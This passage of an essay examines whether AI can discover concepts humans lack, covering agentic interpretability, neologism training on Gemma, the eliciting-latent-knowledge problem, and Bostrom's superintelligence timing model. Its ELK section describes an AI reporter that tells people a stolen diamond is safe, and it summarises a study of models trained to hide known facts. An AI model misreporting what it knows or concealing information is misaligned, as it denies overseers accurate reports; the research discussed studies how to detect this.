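Ted Chiang wrote about this problem long before it came up in AI. His very short story in *Nature*, "Catching crumbs from the table" (2000), takes the form of a journal editorial written 25 years after anyone last submitted original research to the journal. "Metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them as embryos, now do the important science and share it directly from brain to brain. Ordinary scientists study cryptic translations of the results, take metahuman devices apart, and try to work out from a distance what a metahuman laboratory is doing. One instrument they use for this is a metahuman device they don't understand.

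Critics in the story compare these scientists to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were already available. The editorial replies that interpretation still adds to human knowledge, and that people may find uses the metahumans overlooked. It also says that experiments have confirmed one scholar's reading of a decade-old text on genetics. Because interpreters can test their readings, their work is closer to ordinary science than to guesswork.

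### Teaching people a machine's concepts

People could ask the machine to teach them instead of studying its output from outside. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a conversation in which a language model tracks what a person knows and finds confusing, then chooses explanations and exercises to suit. A chess model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, and design puzzles that start from that level.

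Kim and colleagues suggest testing people by asking them to apply the concept to new cases. After the lesson, a player would say which unfamiliar positions show the concept, and researchers would compare these answers with the model's. This would test the player's grasp of the concept more directly than the grandmaster study, which scored players on finding AlphaZero's moves. If researchers can't get the model's own answers, they can measure whether the person improves at the task.

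The proposal comes from a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it depends on the model cooperating. Kim and colleagues accept that it may be the wrong method for a model that deceives people. They also note that models often can't explain their own behaviour, just as native speakers follow grammar rules they can't state.

A related method gives the concept a name. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added invented words to Gemma, a small Google language model. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, and the team adjusted only the new word's numbers. To teach a word for flattery, they paired flattering answers with requests ending "Give me a [new word] answer". They trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions.

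They then asked Gemma what the word meant. To check the reply, they replaced the word in the request with Gemma's description and measured whether it had the same effect. The table shows the results on a scale from 0% (Gemma answered as usual) to 100% (its answers matched the training examples).

| Concept behind the new word | Using the new word | Using a full description | Using the best one-word synonym |
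|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually worked well, although a second, stronger model had written them by summarising Gemma's answers to 12 questions. The word "like" was an exception. Gemma used "like" as often as the new word required, but the description produced less than a third of that effect, so a model can evidently follow a concept without describing it adequately.

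Some of Gemma's explanations were also misleading to people. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms of a word that meant "one-sentence", Gemma offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median answer of Gemini, a much larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words "machine-only synonyms". These synonyms pose a risk for anyone who learns from a machine's explanations, because a familiar English word may affect a model in a way no reader would expect.

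Most of the concepts in the experiment were human ones, which made the results easy to check. The concept closest to a machine's own was answers that Gemini assigns a higher probability to than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time when given a word trained to represent this concept, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. This shows one model learning another's preference, but the team did not test whether people could learn any of the concepts.

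Researchers are also training models that take another model's internal activity as input and answer plain-language questions about it (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). So far the answers are of limited use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave such models unable to describe particular concepts.

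### Thinking you understand

A fluent explanation can make people think they understand something when they don't. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth. In the studies they review, people who searched the internet for explanations and students who answered test questions with an AI's help overestimated their own knowledge. People also reported understanding a phenomenon better after just hearing that scientists understood it.

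Messeri and Crockett describe two further illusions that could affect a whole field. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also treat a tool as neutral even though it reflects its developers' views and choice of data. Messeri and Crockett fear that as AI spreads through research, scientists may "produce more but understand less".

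They argue that better AI models cannot remove these illusions, because the illusions come from how people trust and share knowledge. That seems right about the narrowing of research, but too pessimistic about individual understanding. Asking people to predict new cases, as Kim and colleagues suggest, would quickly expose someone who only felt they had understood, however convincing the explanation had been.

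Not understanding a discovery is also less harmful when people know they don't understand it. Mathematicians led by Johan Commelin used Lean to check a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, who still had doubts about it. According to slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, the mathematicians confirmed and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

### When the machine's answer is the only evidence

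Suppose an AI designs a treatment and people ask it whether the treatment will cause cancer in 30 years. Nobody can check the answer yet. The AI's internal activity may contain information about the risk, but its training may have rewarded answers that people found convincing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem of getting a model to report such information truthfully.

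"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and it chooses a series that leads to a picture people like. That picture can look the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera. To predict the picture in the second case, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere. Its developers therefore train an extra part of the network, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

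People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of these right. A "direct translator" converts the AI's own representation of events into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If a thief fools the camera completely, the direct translator reports that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training on correctly labelled examples won't favour either reporter, and if the people who label the examples make mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. For the treatment, a human simulator would report no cancer risk whenever a careful reviewer would find none.

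Translating an AI's knowledge into human terms is easy if its concepts fit ours. An AI that records what is at every position in space can tell whether a diamond is in a room by checking the positions inside the room. But the AI's most accurate model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "room", so the information needed to answer the question would not be in the concepts we used to ask it. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, an ontology being the set of things a model uses to describe the world.

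One response is to have other AI systems do science and teach people until human concepts catch up. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict something may take much less computing than explaining it. A future version of AlphaFold, for example, might take far less computing to train than a system that could explain why each protein folds as it does. Another response is to penalise complicated reporters, on the grounds that simulating a person is complicated. But if the AI's own model is large and strange enough, a reporter that translates it could be more complicated than one that simulates a person.

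In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 main prizes. The center's *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers depend closely on the AI's internal state. A bad reporter could get around this by using that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. In 2026, Anthropic still listed the problem among tasks that are hard to supervise.

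These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, but they acknowledge that real language models may think mostly in human concepts. If good learners tend to find the same concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, translation should usually be possible. The problem is most serious for discoveries that depend on concepts people lack.

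Experiments so far have tested an easier version of this problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they knew it. The best way to reveal the secret was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. But the secrets were simple facts that people already understand, so the experiments tested how to get around concealment rather than how to translate between different concepts.

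Medical history could provide a harder test. Researchers could train a model only on records up to 1960 and ask which drugs of the time would cause harm decades later. The model could not identify diethylstilbestrol just by copying the reviewers of 1960, because they had missed the danger. Keeping later knowledge out of the records would be difficult, as it is with historical language models. A model could also pass by reasoning with human concepts better than those reviewers did, and still fail to report a harm that people have no concept for.

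## How far should anyone count on such discoveries?

Anyone who expects AI to cure a disease by finding a missing concept is counting on four things: the lack of that concept prevents a cure, a machine will find it, people will be able to test it, and the treatment will reach patients in time. The chance of all four is the product of their separate chances, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The odds in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

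| Step | Cautious odds | Hopeful odds |
|---|---|---|
| A missing concept is the main obstacle | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A machine finds it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| People can test it | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The treatment arrives in time | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All four | about 0.05 | about 0.30 |

Nobody has measured any of these chances, so the totals are illustrations, not forecasts. In the hopeful column, each step is more likely than not to succeed, but the whole chain still fails about seven times in ten.

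Even if a cure for any one disease is unlikely, a cure for at least one of many may be likely. If 20 diseases each had a 5% chance of being cured, and the chances were independent, the chance of curing at least one would be 64%. But the chances aren't independent, because they all depend on how well machines can form concepts. If machines turn out to be bad at it, the second step fails for all 20 diseases, and if they turn out to be good at it, several cures might arrive at once.

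### Cures that need no new concept

AI's chance of helping to cure the disease could be much higher than the 5% for this chain. On the cautious odds, there is a 70% chance that a missing concept is not the main obstacle. If AI succeeds in half of those cases by using known concepts faster, that adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and brings the total to about 40%, most of it from known concepts.

In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that AI will transform science in this way. He says today's systems combine roughly human reasoning with a computer's speed and memory, so they can read every field's literature and notice when several fields have invented the same idea under different names. He quotes Tao, who says people work on one hard problem for months, while AI can try 20 known techniques on 1,000 problems.

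Smith also describes an experiment in which GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, tested 6,000 combinations in each round and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. One commentator estimates that a researcher can test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, so a single round would take that person 17 to 25 years. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because someone who could test only 25 combinations would choose them more carefully, but the saving is real and required no new concept.

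In *A conversation with Claude*, Smith also expresses the bolder hope that AI could use patterns in nature too complicated for anyone to hold in mind, as Krenn and Champion suggest. But he expects a lack of data to limit AI just as it limits people, which matters for the second step in the chain. A machine with plenty of data can often predict well without a new concept, so a new concept would help most where data are scarce, which is also where the machine has the least to learn it from.

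### Can anyone value a concept that nobody has?

Nobody can estimate how likely an unknown concept is to produce a particular result, because nobody can list the concepts people lack or count how many would be useful. People can still estimate what a result would be worth. Ending all ageing-related diseases, for example, would add about 17 years to global life expectancy.

A critic named Fearon raises a similar doubt about superintelligence, asking how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. The example shows that something can matter before anyone has a concept of it, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how likely such discoveries are.

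Science has produced many surprises and will probably produce more, but that record gives no reason to favour one particular hope over another. In 1800, someone who judged the future of medicine only by the concepts doctors then had would have been far too pessimistic. But the same argument can be made for any hope. Inventors of perpetual motion machines, for example, also point out that experts have been wrong before.

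To count on such a discovery, people need evidence about the particular case. When Kelvin calculated the age of the sun, geologists already had signs that the earth was older than his figure allowed, which gave them a specific reason to think his calculation was missing something. In the case of ageing, bowhead whales can live for about 200 years, so a mammal's body can last much longer than a human one does, though nobody knows how to make a human body do the same. Nobody has seen anything overtake light, so hope for a faster-than-light ship has no comparable support.

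### Current expectations

Many people are counting on AI to cure diseases. This was the top hope for AI in a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff took part in August 2026, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now.

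Staff at an AI company may know more about where the technology is going, but they also chose to work there and benefit if it succeeds. A Nobel-level discovery need not involve a new concept. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 chemistry prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, but AlphaFold did not give biologists a new idea of how proteins fold. Even if an AI can make a discovery in 2030, it may be years before that discovery helps a patient.

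When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the typical staff member's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the typical adult's. At the higher rate, an economy doubles in less than four and a half years, and no large economy has kept up that rate for long. Different beliefs about how much time AI saves on each task contributed most to the gap. But saving time on tasks produces that much growth only if nothing else holds the economy back.

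In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will influence the pace of that change more than AI's capabilities will. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

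In medicine, they accept the common reply to talk of rapid cures, that clinical trials will still take years, but they object when the discussion stops there. Once people know that trials are the bottleneck, they can ask how to make testing faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation. In the cautious column, raising the last step from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the total by 60%. Better trials would also help every treatment based on familiar ideas, so improving them is a safer investment than one that depends on a machine finding a new concept.

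Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is a reason to consider the second step less likely, because chess, Go and formal proofs can all be checked quickly and a new concept of a disease could not. However, the test used agents from 2026, and the team plans to repeat it as models improve.

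### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

If superintelligence could cure ageing, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths, but building it too early might kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these risks against each other and compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only people alive today, not future generations, a restriction philosophers call a person-affecting view.

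His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligence, their yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and stay there. Life expectancy would then be about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

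which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting is worthwhile only as long as another year would lower the risk enough to make up for the deaths from other causes that year. The table shows some of Bostrom's results. The last column, calculated from the same assumptions, gives the remaining risk when a wait ends.

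| Yearly fall in the risk, relative to its current level | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Risk left after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

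The risks in the last column are alarming, even though the waits look moderate. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best choice in the model is to go ahead with a 19% chance that everyone dies.

The answers also depend heavily on people's values. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after launch would also be twice as good, the best wait is zero again.

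In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. Under that assumption, society should often develop the system quickly, then pause before using it widely, usually for a few months or years.

All these results depend on the assumption that a successful superintelligence can stop ageing. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that it can, by any route, and that people otherwise have 40 years left. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is 1%, the acceptable risk falls to 25%, and the 9.4-year wait in the table grows to about 22 years. Someone who doubts that AI can stop ageing should therefore be much less willing to hurry.

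### Objections to the gamble

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe. He also thinks most people would refuse the bet. He expects they would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He argues that nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

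The comparison with surgery is weak on consent. A patient decides for one person, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everybody, including healthy children who could safely wait decades. Bostrom does discuss how the best timing differs between groups. The old and the sick gain more from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off tends to favour launching sooner. But that argument is about whose interests count and doesn't settle who gets to decide.

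In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out, though he doesn't claim it is correct. One critic answered that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on any slim hope of immortality. Another participant defended Bostrom's approach, citing research in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

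Taking future people into account doesn't automatically rule out every risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, because other dangers build up during a delay. It warned that a larger risk would be rational for people who care only about their own survival. Bostrom's model fits that warning, because its limits on acceptable risk are far higher when it counts only people alive now.

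The best time to pause is also in dispute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that learning about safety early protects people for longer, but that some of what researchers learn will not apply to later, more capable systems. In one example, pausing when AI can take over coding cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later pause does better. Bostrom's more detailed model favours a later pause, largely because it assumes that the final system is the most useful one to study. Nobody has the data to tell which model's assumptions are right.

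Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a badly managed pause could make matters worse. For example, the work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a short pause might become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. He gives no odds for these possibilities, but they explain why someone could want more time and still oppose a particular plan for getting it.

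### Concepts that open the way to weapons

The concept of a pathogen led to vaccines and antibiotics but also let governments develop biological weapons. Nuclear physics explained why the sun shines and led to the hydrogen bomb. A new concept would probably also have harmful uses, and nobody could list them in advance.

In a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are both good and bad, and a black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but they have no way to put a ball back. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials, instead of needing uranium or plutonium that only a large programme can produce. Physicists could not have known whether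 a bomb would be easy or hard to make until they had done the physics.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in 2025 that deep scientific understanding is itself dangerous, because it may reveal cheap and simple ways to cause enormous harm. Making an AI obey its users would not remove this danger, because some users would ask for those methods.

Researchers have more control than the urn analogy suggests, since they choose which questions to study and often learn to defend against a danger from the same science that created it. Germ theory, for example, has saved far more lives than biological weapons have taken. But that record is little comfort if a single black ball could destroy civilization. Anyone who expects unknown concepts to bring great benefits because science has surprised people before should also expect some of the surprises to be dangerous.

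The danger is unusually clear for interstellar travel because it follows from known physics. A 1,000-tonne ship moving at a tenth of light speed has about 2,000 times the energy of the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. Anyone who could send people to another star in 42 years could also crash the ship into a country and destroy much of it.

Harmful uses may also arrive sooner than helpful ones. A company has to spend years showing that a drug is safe, while someone who wants to spread a disease doesn't need safety trials. If people are slow to adopt discoveries they don't understand, their caution will delay cures more than weapons.

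### Relying on AI without depending on it

One sensible policy is to keep funding research that does not depend on AI, because progress against ageing would make it easier to wait for safer superintelligence. Suppose people became confident that such research would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. In Bostrom's model, waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would now.

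The drawback of this policy is that a scientist might spend five years on a problem that an AI will solve in an afternoon. The risk is smallest for work that AI cannot speed up, such as following patients for decades or storing blood samples for later study. The resulting data and samples would be useful whether or not machines ever supply a new concept, because AI systems would need them too.

Another policy is to use AI discoveries in stages, starting where a mistake would be small and reversible. A hospital could try an AI's unexplained treatment on a few very ill patients before offering it to healthy people. Bostrom suggests something similar for AI itself. Developers would launch a system early if it kept passing safety tests and wait if it failed, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests he imagines are weak, though. A system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe would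 pass one of them 90% of the time, and a system with a 20% chance would pass 80% of the time. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but passing them doesn't show that a system is safe. Staged use also fails if the first serious mistake is one that people can't recover from.

Researchers could also hold back their most dangerous results, as physicists tried to do with nuclear fission. In 1939 Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions, but a team in Paris published anyway. American physicists later kept such work out of the journals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that their papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

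Dangerous results would be harder to hold back if they depended on a concept people don't have. Reviewers can refuse to publish instructions for making a known virus, but they may not recognise the danger in an idea they can't follow. They could ask an AI to judge it, but they would have to trust an answer they couldn't check.

Secrecy may not last long. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so another laboratory may soon make the same discovery. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Better ventilation and spare hospital beds, for example, would help against many diseases, including one based on biology that nobody has thought of yet.
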